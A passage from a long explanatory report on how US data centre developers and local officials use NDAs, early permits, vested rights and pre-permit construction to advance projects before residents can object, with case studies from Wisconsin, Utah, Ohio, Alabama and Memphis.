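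The agendas and minutes of both meetings do not mention a data centre. The November agreement does, so a resident who had asked for it would have found out. The corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, and in December 2025 Meta confirmed that it was the company behind the $1 billion campus. The first reply to Meta's Facebook post came from a resident, who wrote, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline ..."

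Trent Campbell, who leads the corporation, says that officials had identified the site for a major development as early as 2019, and that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the data centre would go ahead. That uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for silence in early 2024, but a weaker one for November, when the city was setting up a tax district for the project.

Wisconsin Watch investigated Beaver Dam's data centre and six other large projects in Wisconsin. The seven are together worth more than $57 billion, and local officials had signed NDAs for four of them. Menomonie signed one with Balloonist in February 2024, and two months later its council changed a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centres. The city announced a $1.6 billion proposal more than a year after that. Kenosha signed with Microsoft. Janesville instead asked publicly for data centre proposals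 first, in July 2025, and signed its NDA two months later.

The other three communities had no NDAs but didn't necessarily tell residents sooner. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, staff were working with the developer QTS by March 2025, seven months before the village announced a $12 billion proposal. In one email, the village planner discussed when to seek approvals, including annexation of the land, and acknowledged that it would be difficult to do so without disclosing details. The email shows that staff considered seeking approvals before telling residents much, but not why.

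In January 2026, only one of the four projects with NDAs was under construction, compared with two of the three without. Seven projects are too few to measure the effect of an NDA. But officials can evidently keep a project quiet without one, and signing one doesn't guarantee that the project gets built.

### What counts as notice

A public notice is supposed to end a project's secrecy, but in Juab County, Utah, the notice is what people dispute. In April 2026 the county's planning commission approved a data centre campus of up to ten buildings on 361 acres of farmland outside Mona, a town of about 2,000 people. Moilanen's *‘It’s devastating for us’* puts the cost at $10 billion. The county posted notice of the 15 April hearing on its website on 2 April. The hearing lasted four minutes, and nobody spoke against the project.

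Taylor Flake, whose ranch is across the road, found out in August, when a gas company's representative asked to run a pipeline through his land to supply the data centre.

The developer needed a conditional use permit, which allows a project on land zoned for something else if it meets certain conditions. The county doesn't require anyone to notify neighbours about that permit, according to KSL's *The size of 20 Costcos* (2026). If the developer had asked to rezone the land from agricultural to industrial, the rules would have required letters to landowners within 1,000 feet before a final decision. Flake would almost certainly have received one.

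KSL's *Mona residents question approval process for proposed $10B data center* reports that Clint Painter, who chairs the county commission, said the county had posted the notice in the three places the state requires and in the newspaper. Residents say that the notices did not indicate that a data centre was up for discussion, and that the project's name resembled that of another development nearby. Both accounts may be true, because a notice could meet every legal requirement and still give neighbours no reason to attend.

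Residents appealed on 15 September. Appeals are due within 30 days, so if the period began with the vote, it ended in mid-May, about three months before Flake heard of the project. According to KSL's *Mona residents file appeal seeking to overturn approval of data center project*, Flake argues that the appeal is on time because the county didn't post the minutes recording the approval until late August. Painter doubted that the county could reverse the approval "without incurring millions of dollars in lawsuits from the developer". The county felt bound by the permit alone, though the developer had not yet submitted a site plan and no one had spent money on construction.

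A state-created board approved a $3.6 billion data center campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, before the project was publicly announced. Applied Digital negotiated the deal with the board under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. Every board member signed an NDA, as did the parish assessor and at least five state senators. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the project in May, and residents got a town hall meeting in June.

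Residents had heard rumours since late 2025, but officials either did not answer their questions or told them the details were confidential. At the town hall, officials and company representatives said an environmental study had found negligible effects, then acknowledged they would not release it. Through records requests, reporters found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, covering several types of project.

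Applied Digital and the board also disagree about who is responsible for the secrecy. The board's director said the company required the NDAs. Wes Cummins, the company's chief executive, said it generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public. If both are right, the officials had agreed to keep the project confidential while the company was leaving the announcement to them.

### Why low attention helps

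In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's main finding about companies' influence over government is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. His evidence includes rules on corporate takeovers, a subject most voters ignore. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, describes a Dutch committee dominated by managers. The committee preserved companies' defences against hostile takeovers, which was what managers wanted most, though it could be mistaken for a failure.

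Most people would find takeover rules dull even if they heard about them, but most would care about a very large data centre next door. A developer can therefore count on low attention only while the project is hidden, and has to get as much as possible signed before it becomes public. Local reporters can cut that period short, and Miklian found 43 counties where they covered a data centre dispute before the project's recorded announcement. Culpepper revisited his argument a decade later in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) and judged that this kind of low-profile lobbying still seemed to be thriving.

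Justin Kollar's *Governing the Cloud* describes the agreements that companies and officials in Oregon sign while attention is low. It covers Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Intel in The Dalles, Hillsboro, and Morrow and Umatilla counties. Kollar found that officials adjusted tax incentives, utility programmes and land-use rules to secure the projects. Power purchase agreements, special electricity rates, confidentiality agreements and fast-track siting moved decisions out of public debate and into contracts and executive offices.

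Negotiating power supply and tax terms together weakens the public hearing. A planning commission normally considers land use. If the utility has already agreed to supply the power and the city has already settled the tax terms, a resident who makes a good case about noise is asking the commission to disrupt agreements it didn't make. Miklian, drawing on Kollar's work, writes that this helps make a project look like a fait accompli. Kollar's cases are places where the companies did build, so they can't show how often such packages fail once residents learn of them.

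### Which terms need secrecy, and until when

Developers have reasons for secrecy unrelated to neighbours. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* quotes Neila Wilson, who oversees data centre engineering at Visa, telling an industry event that "the price goes up exponentially" once a seller knows who is buying. Tricia Braun, who runs a Wisconsin industry group, says companies don't want competitors to know where they are building or how fast. Cummins cites securities law, because plans for a new campus can move a listed company's share price and an NDA keeps officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. Microsoft also cites security, and says developers may not have all the details at the start of a project.

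These reasons are mostly sound, but they cover different information and stop applying at different times.

| Reason | What it justifies hiding | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Land prices | The buyer and its purpose | Once the developer has contracts for the land it needs |
| Competitors | Location, size and schedule | At the first public application, if not before |
| Insider trading | A listed company's unannounced plans | When the company announces them |
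| Design and security | Detailed plans and security controls | Possibly never |
| Unsettled plans | Nothing, since officials can publish provisional figures | Not applicable |

In Mason County, the secrecy continued after concerns about land prices no longer justified it. By October 2025, 18 of the 20 landowners had signed, and Tyler McHugh, the director of the county's industrial development authority, said the developer could build around Grosser, but the company's name was still secret.

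McHugh said he also kept quiet because if he told people everything he knew, they would put it on Facebook, it would become "a huge mess", and companies don't want to deal with that. This is one of the few cases where an official handling a deal openly linked secrecy to the objections he expected. His comment is evidence only of his own reasons, not the company's.

The securities argument is stronger for Applied Digital than for the largest companies. A $3.6 billion campus matters to Applied Digital's shareholders, but a $1 billion one is unlikely to move the share price of Meta, which is worth more than a trillion dollars. Any company can also resolve the securities concern by announcing the project.

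None of these reasons justifies hiding tax breaks or expected water and power use until the day of a vote. A county that knows what another county gave away can negotiate better terms, which gives developers a reason to hide tax breaks and the public a reason to want them published. Miklian cites research showing that governments have often paid incentives for location decisions that companies had already made, and residents can't check whether this happened if the terms are secret.

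The best argument for NDAs is that officials would know less without them. Mason County's attorney, who signed one, called it the only way for elected officials to stay informed. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, says that NDAs make companies more willing to negotiate and bring more people into the talks, and that without them her agency's work "just doesn't happen". But a $10 billion data centre is being built without NDAs in Louisiana's West Feliciana Parish, where officials posted the water and power agreements, the appraisals and the signed deal on the parish website. This shows that at least one developer will accept such terms, though others may not.

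A compromise is to allow confidential early talks but end the confidentiality well before a vote. Braun herself says the public should hear about a project when it is ready for elected officials to consider approvals, after staff have checked the zoning, water and power. Prescott Balch, who helped defeat a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, says this is too late. Beaver Dam didn't meet even Braun's standard, because its council voted on the predevelopment agreement seven months before the public announcement.

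### When secrecy backfires

In St. Charles, Missouri, an unnamed company proposed a 440-acre data centre called "Project Cumulus" through a smaller firm. The mayor, bound by an NDA, pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details, but they refused, citing competition. Thousands of residents joined the campaign against the project, and the developers withdrew. In August 2025 the city banned data centre construction for a year.

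Amazon's "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion proposal near Tucson, Arizona, failed after someone leaked it to a local news outlet. Pima County officials were under an NDA, but the project also needed water and power from the city of Tucson, whose leaders said they had not been informed until late in the process. The city council rejected the project, and one member said she had never seen Tucson so united against anything.

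The timing of the binding votes explains much of the difference between Tucson and Beaver Dam. Beaver Dam's council had already approved the agreement and the tax district when residents found out. Tucson's council still had a decisive vote to take, and the secrecy had given its members their own reason to object. An early vote helps a developer only if the same council can't easily undo it. In Menomonie, the council had changed the ordinance in secret, but the mayor put the project on hold in September 2025, two months after the announcement, and the council reversed the change the following January.

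Some developers now see openness as an advantage. David Tolson, who runs DBT Data, says his company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects for withholding the end user's name and other details. DBT promised to share its plans before filing them. This is the company's own account, but it fits what happened in St. Charles and Tucson.

There is also some evidence on how much the secrecy itself bothers people. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres into support, opposition or neither. They then grouped the 243 opposing posts by argument. The largest group, 42.8 per cent, was about the use of resources such as water and electricity. The second largest, 34.2 per cent, was about contested siting and secrecy.

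The second figure probably overstates how many people object to secrecy. The researchers grouped the short explanations that the model wrote for each post, not the posts. The most typical words in the siting and secrecy group include "power", "electricity", "grid" and "tax", but none refers to secrecy. The example they quote from that group is about a Canadian province trying to attract a data centre while warning of power shortages. Reddit users who post about data centres also may not live near one. The study is better evidence that people object both to how officials approve data centres and to the resources the centres use than that a third of opponents care mainly about NDAs.

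### Microsoft's reversal and the state bills

On 18 March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments. In *Putting communities first*, the company says it is contacting governments around the world to end existing ones. It will still try to keep some trade secrets from public release, such as the detailed specifications and security controls it submits for building permits. Critics in Wisconsin welcomed the change, but one group said companies rarely make such announcements until communities are "already pushing back pretty hard", according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026).

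The promise covers only agreements with local governments, not those with landowners or with developers who build for large technology companies. Many of these developers have signed NDAs that stop them from naming the end user even after they announce a project. At a legislative hearing in Ohio, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to ban or limit these NDAs. By 21 August 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data centre transparency measure, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). A Utah bill that would have let residents sue to void an agreement stalled in the Senate. North Dakota's governor called a transparency bill unnecessary (News From The States, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*,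 2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, acted without legislation and banned NDAs on data centre projects at the agencies he oversees.

California's bill became law on 27 September. According to *SB 994* (2026), a page on the bill tracker GovBuddy, it voids NDAs signed after 1 January 2027 but exempts officials in charter cities and counties, which include Los Angeles and San Jose. It also makes exceptions for trade secrets, proprietary information and financial information. If "financial information" covers tax terms, local officials could still hide the part of a deal that costs the public most.

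Banning NDAs would probably have changed little in DeForest, where officials kept quiet without one, or in Juab County, where residents' complaint is about the hearing notice, which the county posted online 13 days before the vote. In Mason County, Kentucky's public records law would still have let officials withhold documents about a company's interest in a site until someone had disclosed that interest. After Project Blue, Pima County went further by requiring officials to disclose a project's details once its NDAs expire, 90 days before any county body votes on it, according to AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a policy guide.

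## Permits, construction and the legal right to finish

A private builder's early spending seldom gives a council an economic reason to let it finish, but the council may have a legal reason. Local governments in the United States can usually change their zoning rules, and the new rules normally apply to anything not yet built. The main exception is a vested right, which lets a developer who has gone far enough under the old rules finish under them. A council that refuses may face a court order or a claim for damages.

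States disagree about how far a project must progress before the builder has a legal right to finish it. Their rules determine whether a builder gains more by applying for permits early or by starting construction early.

### Permit, spending and good faith

Courts in most states recognize a developer's right to finish a project if the developer holds a valid permit and has spent a substantial sum or done substantial work in good-faith reliance on it. California's Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco had spent more than $2 million on a housing tract in Orange County, including grading and storm drains, and said that delay was costing it over $7,000 a day. But it had no building permits when a new coastal law took effect, so the court held that it needed permission under that law.

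In a minority of states, a developer gains the right to build under the existing rules on the day it applies for a permit. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), Washington State's Supreme Court said it preferred a fixed date to examining each side's moves and countermoves to find when the developer's spending became substantial. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 1960 that a city could not refuse a building permit under a rule adopted after the owner had applied, if the application met the rules in force at the time. Ohio developers now use this principle to challenge data centre bans. According to Scioto Post, one of them, K-Nova, argues that its rights "freeze" on the day it files, so a village must ignore a moratorium conceived weeks later.

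Suppose a developer applies for a permit on 1 March. On 1 April the council publishes a proposal to ban the project. The city still issues the permit on 1 May, and by 1 June the developer has poured the foundations. The table shows which rules would apply if the council adopted the ban on 15 May or on 15 June.

| What the state protects | Ban adopted 15 May | Ban adopted 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Any project from its application date | Old rules | Old rules |
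| A permit plus substantial spending | Ban applies | Old rules |
| A permit plus substantial spending, unless the council had published its proposal before issuing the permit | Ban applies | Ban applies |

Under the second rule, a developer who receives a permit on 1 May and has read the council's proposal should build as fast as it can. Under the first, it has no legal reason to hurry construction, but it has a strong reason to file before anybody hears of the project. Residents who find out after the filing can still argue that the project breaks the existing rules, but they can no longer change the rules that apply to it. It isn't obvious which rule is worse for residents, because the spending rule gives them more time but also gives the developer a reason to build during that time.

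Councils can respond to early filing by refusing to accept applications. In DeKalb County, Georgia, planning staff refused to process an application because a moratorium barred the county from accepting data centre applications as well as approving them. DeKalb County (2026) defended the refusal before its zoning appeals board and called the applicant's vested rights argument premature.

### When a permit gives no protection

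A permit that officials had no power to issue generally creates no right to finish. New York City issued a permit for a 31-storey building on East 96th Street, where the zoning allowed only 19 storeys. The city noticed the error during construction and revoked the permit for the extra floors. The state's highest court sided with the city in 1988, and the top 12 floors were eventually removed.

The same reasoning can undo a rezoning. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld a ruling that Prince William County had approved a large data centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield without properly advertising the proposal or making its text available, according to *Virginia Court of Appeals Deals Blow to Data Center Complex* by the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that fought the project. A developer who benefits from poor public notice therefore risks having the approval voided.

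Good faith is harder to determine. Spending in reliance on a permit counts, while spending to get ahead of a rule the developer knows is coming may not, but the invoices look the same in both cases. Some courts avoid the question of motive by asking whether the new rule was already pending. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Boron Oil v. Kimple* (1971) that a town could refuse a building permit if it had already publicly announced that it was considering a zoning change that would forbid the project. Under this test the developer's motive hardly matters, and a council that announces its proposal early enough doesn't have to enact it before the developer applies for a permit.

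### Prologis and the voters of Trenton

Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people in south-western Ohio, agreed in spring 2024 to sell about 140 acres of its industrial park to the developer Prologis for a data centre that Amazon Web Services will use. A city official signed a non-disclosure agreement. Most residents learned of the sale when it closed in autumn 2025, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026).

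The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in the industrial district, started approving plans in September and issued a zoning certificate on 16 December (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). A neighbour appealed against the site plan's approval on 29 April 2026, and the appeal failed in June. Prologis says the city kept issuing permits while the appeal was pending. WCPO's *Trenton Planning Commission approves data center site plan in 10-minute meeting* describes a commission vote on a site plan for a project already under construction.

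In July residents tried another approach, petitioning to amend the city charter to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. They had 336 valid signatures, but the council refused to put the amendment to voters, saying the petition needed 820, a tenth of all registered voters. On 1 September the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the petition needed only 128, a tenth of those who voted in the last city election, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

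The amendment passed on 3 November with about 80 per cent of the vote. Prologis's project would draw 250 megawatts, ten times the limit. On 9 November the residents' lawyers demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate, and three days later Prologis sued the city in federal court. The company says it has spent more than $42 million and that the amendment can't lawfully apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that work on the site was continuing on 16 November. News reports up to early December mentioned no ruling.

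Prologis has a strong case on these dates. It received its certificate almost eleven months before the vote, so it would probably do well under either an application rule or a spending rule. The residents would not gain much if a court ignored what Prologis spent after a ban became a possibility. In August, while the ballot petition was before the Ohio Supreme Court, the developer told the judges it had already spent $38 million, according to The Times Leader's *Court allows construction company to argue for data center* (2026), so only about a tenth of the $42 million was spent later. The residents have a better chance if they can show that the certificate was invalid from the start.

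Yet the $42 million Prologis has spent is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $3 billion that a site of this size would cost without servers and networking, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt. The project would still be cheap to stop. A builder can gain a vested right long before finishing becomes the sensible choice, and needs a valid certificate and a few months of earthworks to be protected from a later vote.

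Residents also doubt that the city will defend the ban vigorously. It sold the land, approved the project and fought the petition, though it has said it will defend the lawsuit. On 19 November a group of residents asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal", according to *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge* (Nissley, 2026).

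In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital sued the township, and their settlement allowed a $7 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI to go ahead. A neighbour asked to intervene, alleging that the township had never voted on the settlement in public. The judge refused, saying the neighbour had no right to join a closed case, Planet Detroit reports.

### The same question in other places

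Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter zoning for data centres in October 2026. On 12 November, its planning commission approved a data centre 5–0 under the old ordinance because the developers had applied before the change. The chairman said that the commission's job was to judge the plan against the old rules. Pennsylvania law protects this kind of plan from later zoning changes once a developer files it, regardless of the pending-rule test for building permits. The developers had no building permits and still needed state approvals for sewers and stormwater, but filing the plan was enough to keep it under the old rules. They said that they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible, which suggests that the new rules would not have ruined the project.

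A developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt cryptocurrency mining project in Chatham County, North Carolina, when the county imposed a one-year moratorium in February. A state judge exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. North Carolina also usually lets applicants choose which version of the rules applies if the rules change while their application is pending.

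DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, had less success in Tennessee. It wanted to build a data centre next to the Nashville Zoo and sued after the city's council paused permits. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reports that a federal court largely dismissed the suit in October 2026. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* seems to describe the same dismissal, and reports that the judge found the developer inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the company could file again.

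Nashville's moratorium ended on 1 December. Later that week, the city's zoning appeals board ruled that DC BLOX had no vested right to build under the old rules and must follow the new ones, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). The company can appeal. Unlike in Birmingham or Bethlehem, the pause gave the council time to write rules that, at least for now, apply to the project that had alarmed people.

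In April 2026 the supervisors of Imperial County, California, approved a plan to combine several parcels for a data centre of nearly a million square feet, but in June, after months of backlash, they declared a 45-day moratorium. *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the developer, Sebastian Rucci, said he would ask a court to block the moratorium because the county had shown no true emergency. He would be challenging the moratorium itself rather than claiming a vested right. That was probably the wiser choice, since a developer who has permission to merge parcels but no building permit is in a weaker position than Avco was.

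Across these cases, the state and the type of approval seem to have mattered more than the amount spent. Avco lost in 1976 after spending $2 million on its project, many times that in today's money, while Bethlehem's developers won with only a set of drawings.

### Moratoria that exempt what has started

A council can also concede projects already under way by writing its new rules only for future ones. Birmingham, Alabama, is the best-documented example. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is building a 300-megawatt data centre called BHM01 in the city's Oxmoor area. When the council paused applications in March 2026, city officials said the project was exempt because its approval process had already begun. The rules that followed in June set 20 requirements for future facilities, according to Blevins (2026), in *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*.

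BirminghamWatch's *New Legal Filing Suggests Birmingham Helped Developers Evade Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports the project's dates from a court filing by two residents who are suing to stop it. A Nebius affiliate acquired roughly 80 acres on 1 October 2025. On 16 December the city gave public notice that it intended to write data centre rules. The developers requested the building permit on 7 January, 22 days after the notice, and the council approved the moratorium on 3 March. In April the developers filed for permits for the second phase, which would add 200 of the project's 300 megawatts.

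The residents call this a scheme to outrun regulation and argue that a court should disregard the developers' potential losses because the developers acted in bad faith. They also dispute the size of those losses. They say the original owners sold the land for $20 million, and that a series of sales on a single day between companies connected to the project raised the price to about $90 million.

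The dates are consistent with a developer hurrying to file before a rule took effect, but also with one that bought land in October and needed three months to prepare an application. The published evidence includes no statement by Nebius or its partners linking the January filing to the December notice, so it shows that the timing helped the project but doesn't establish the motive. Nebius has a weaker claim to the exemption for the second phase, because the permit applications for that phase came five weeks after the moratorium began. If a court treated each phase separately, the exemption might cover only a third of the planned power.

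The obvious flaw in Birmingham's approach is the eleven weeks between notice and moratorium. Cities publish proposals in advance so that people can comment, but developers can use advance notice of a ban to file before it takes effect. A temporary halt that takes effect immediately, as in Imperial County, avoids this problem but gives developers grounds to complain that nobody consulted them.

Voters sometimes accept the same limit. After a dispute over a very large data centre, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an ordinance requiring voter approval for future development projects. In October, a judge upheld it against a business group's challenge (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*).

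Fear of litigation explains much of this caution. Hill County, the first county in Texas to pass a one-year ban, rescinded it a week after the developer sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In Urbana, Ohio, Thor Equities submitted a site plan in February and the council paused construction the next month. The company's federal suit depends on that timing, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). Hexa Builders is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, after a ban there, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That sum includes the project's lost value, which goes well beyond recovering money already spent. A small town's lawyer may recommend an exemption without believing such a claim would succeed.

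### Why winning late may not stop a building

A lawsuit doesn't normally halt construction. Unless a court orders otherwise, the permit stays in force and the builder can keep working through the hearing, the ruling and any appeal. An opponent who wants to keep the site as it is must therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that can stop work until the judge decides the case.

When asked to halt construction, judges generally weigh whether the opponent is likely to win, whether the opponent would suffer harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the builder, and what serves the public. Progress on site changes both the harm to the opponent and how it compares with the harm to the builder. Before any clearing, a forest or a quiet street can still be protected, and a halt would idle little of the builder's equipment. A year later, the trees are gone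 and a halt would leave crews and cranes idle.

Opponents of a $1 billion data center project in Pine Island, Minnesota, with Google as its first tenant, challenged it before construction was due to start in July 2026. In May a judge issued a temporary restraining order after an environmental group questioned the project's environmental review. The developer estimated that delay could cost it about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. Five million dollars is about half a per cent of the project's price.

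The cost of a bond can also keep neighbours from getting such an order. Courts usually require the winner of a preliminary injunction to post one, to compensate the builder if the injunction turns out to be wrong. At the earlier estimate of $3.8 billion a year for an idle gigawatt, a six-month halt to a finished 250-megawatt site would cost its owner around $475 million. Judges can set a much smaller bond, and some ask public interest groups for only a nominal sum. But a homeowner can't count on that, and the builder's potential losses grow with every server it installs.

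Builders can also argue that opponents waited too long. Judges may refuse relief to someone who knew about a project but sued only after the builder had spent money on it. This is reasonable when a neighbour watched the work going on, but much less so when officials had signed NDAs or the only notice was one that few people would have recognised, and judges can take this into account.

A related defence is that opponents skipped a required step. In Birmingham, Nebius and the city argued that residents should have appealed to the zoning board before going to court. The residents' lawyer replied that nobody had notified the public of the decision they were supposed to appeal. At the time, the zoning ordinance didn't mention data centres, and the planning director had put the project into an existing category. According to WBHM (2026), the judge ruled that the director's choice of category raised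 a question of law that didn't have to go to the board first. The case could continue, but the ruling didn't stop the work.

If a building is finished before the case ends, a court may find the dispute moot, meaning that no order could now give the opponents anything useful. New York's highest court did so in *Dreikausen v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (2002), a case about a condominium in Long Beach. The court wrote that "a race to completion cannot be determinative", and it considered whether the builder had acted in bad faith and whether the work could easily be undone. But it gave most weight to whether the challengers had tried to halt construction, and they had not done enough. Because the rule protects opponents who ask for a halt early, it is of little use to people who learn of a project late.

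Data centres open in stages, so a court that can't sensibly order the removal of a running hall can still forbid the next one. In Lowell, Massachusetts, residents asked a judge in July to stop an existing data centre from installing and running eight more diesel generators while their case continues, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Judge Hears Arguments in Challenge to Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026).

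Residents of Ahwatukee, in Phoenix, Arizona, plan to seek $11 million from the city, alleging that it improperly let a data centre go ahead despite updated zoning rules (Klepp, 2026, *Ahwatukee residents will seek $11 million from Phoenix over data center construction*). If they win, the city's taxpayers would pay the compensation, and the data centre could remain.

### Is the right to finish fair?

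The argument for vesting is that it protects builders who followed the rules. A builder may have bought land that the city had zoned for the purpose, paid engineers, obtained its permits and hired people. If the council could then change its mind, the builder would lose money because it had trusted the government. Lenders would charge more or refuse to lend, and a permit would be worth little until the building had opened. Councils could also wait until a builder had sunk too much money into a project to walk away easily, and then demand concessions.

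Vesting protects unpopular projects of every kind, including apartment blocks and homeless shelters. If it were weakened for data centres, neighbours could use the weaker rules against housing as well. Barr's complaint that local groups in New York already hold too many vetoes applies here.

The argument against vesting is that a builder can secure an approval before opponents have had time to organise. Trenton's residents had a few weeks between learning of the sale and the issue of the zoning certificate, and the city had not released specific plans or studies. Prologis relied on the city's word, but the city gave it before most voters knew there was anything to decide. A rule that automatically protects such an approval also rewards the builder and the council for finishing quickly. The builder's reliance is weakest where it knew of the objections and went ahead, because it chose to risk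 its rights not vesting in time.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Fairness to the builder requires a date after which the rules stop changing, but it needn't be the date of a filing that nobody else has seen. A state could count a developer's spending toward the right to finish only after the neighbours had received a letter that plainly described the project and the time for appeals had run out. A builder who kept a project quiet would then delay its own protection. Appeals would need a short deadline, or opponents could use them to stall the project.

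## Building or running equipment before the environmental permit

A vested right protects a builder from rules that change after construction starts, but not from rules already in force. One of the oldest such rules, in the US Clean Air Act, requires a permit before anyone builds a large new source of air pollution. A builder who wants to start early has to comply, find an exemption or break the law.

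### Why the permit comes first

Congress added the rule in 1977. In areas that meet federal air standards, it generally covers any new plant with the potential to emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Some listed industries have a lower threshold. "Potential to emit" means what the equipment would release if it ran at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit keeps emissions lower. States run most of the permit programmes under plans approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and those plans often require permits for smaller sources too.

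An applicant has to model how the plant would affect local air, and the public can read the application and comment. The agency then sets an emission limit based on the best available control technology, meaning the largest reduction it considers achievable for that plant after weighing cost and energy use.

The order of permitting and construction matters because an agency that weighs cost may demand less of an existing plant than it would have demanded of the same plant before construction. A control device that is cheap to include in a design may need extra space, new foundations and a long shutdown if the owner adds it later. The choice of site is even harder to reopen. With a preconstruction permit, the agency decides while the unrecoverable spending in the formula for half-built projects is still close to zero.

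### Irreversible commitments

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, applies the same idea to the federal government's own decisions. An agency must study the environmental effects of a major project, including any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Courts have interpreted that phrase to require the agency to finish its study before it makes such a commitment.

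A government can commit itself to a project before any physical work begins. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases that the Forest Service had issued in Idaho and Wyoming. The agency planned to study the effects later, when a company asked to drill. The court accepted this delay for leases that let the government forbid all activity on the surface. It rejected the delay for the others because, by signing them, the government had given up its power to refuse drilling altogether before anyone had drilled a well. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry reasoned similarly when it found that opening a planning procedure had made a railway harder to stop.

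Congress put a similar rule into the Endangered Species Act in 1978, a few months after the Supreme Court blocked the Tellico Dam to protect the snail darter. While an agency consults wildlife officials about a project, neither the agency nor a company seeking its permit may make a commitment that rules out reasonable alternatives.

These rules rarely apply to data centres because they mostly depend on a federal decision, such as a permit or a lease of public land, and most developers build on private land. An air permit doesn't trigger an environmental review either, because another federal law exempts decisions under the Clean Air Act. For many data centres, the air permit is the only environmental approval required before construction.

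### What a builder may do while it waits

Federal regulations forbid a builder to "begin actual construction" without the permit. They define this as permanent physical work on an emissions unit, the equipment that pollutes, and give foundations and underground pipes as examples. From the 1980s, the EPA read the definition broadly to also cover structures built to hold or support that equipment.

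In September 2025 the EPA narrowed that reading. It told the air agency in Maricopa County, Arizona, where the chipmaker TSMC is building factories, that before getting its permit a company could build parts of a site that emit nothing. It also said it would propose a rule in 2026 to add the change to the regulations. Without a final rule, the change is only guidance. The old definition remains in force, a court can reject the agency's interpretation, and states can apply stricter definitions in their own plans.

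The EPA has a reasonable case, since a permit can take a year or more and an office wall doesn't pollute. But a server hall doesn't pollute either, because the emissions come from the generators and turbines. Under the narrower reading, a developer could therefore finish the hall while the agency was still considering the equipment that would power it.

The hall also protects the project from refusal more than any other part does, because the owner could recover little of its cost. Officials are supposed to ignore that potential loss, since a builder who starts before getting the permit accepts the risk. But they would be deciding whether to leave a finished building without power, and residents who objected to the location would be commenting after the hall was built there.

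### Turbines in Memphis

xAI went much further than building a hall early. In March 2024 one of its subsidiaries leased a site in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, for Colossus 1, its first large data centre. By August, 16 gas turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering it. By the end of March 2025 there were 35, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. Neither company had applied for an air permit before installing the first turbines, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in a later case. The county health department's position at the time was that turbines staying for less than a year didn't need one.

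Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood beside the site, held public meetings with local groups and wrote hundreds of letters. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines and capped their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, at 87 tons a year. The campaign probably contributed to that limit. But by then Colossus 1 had been running for most of a year, so the county was no longer deciding whether the neighbourhood should have a gas plant and a data centre.

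At one meeting Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP takes this to mean that xAI intended to use unpermitted turbines again, but Mayo may have meant the design or the building schedule. Even on the NAACP's reading, the remark shows only that xAI planned to repeat a method that had worked, not that it chose the method to get ahead of objectors.

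### Trailers in Southaven

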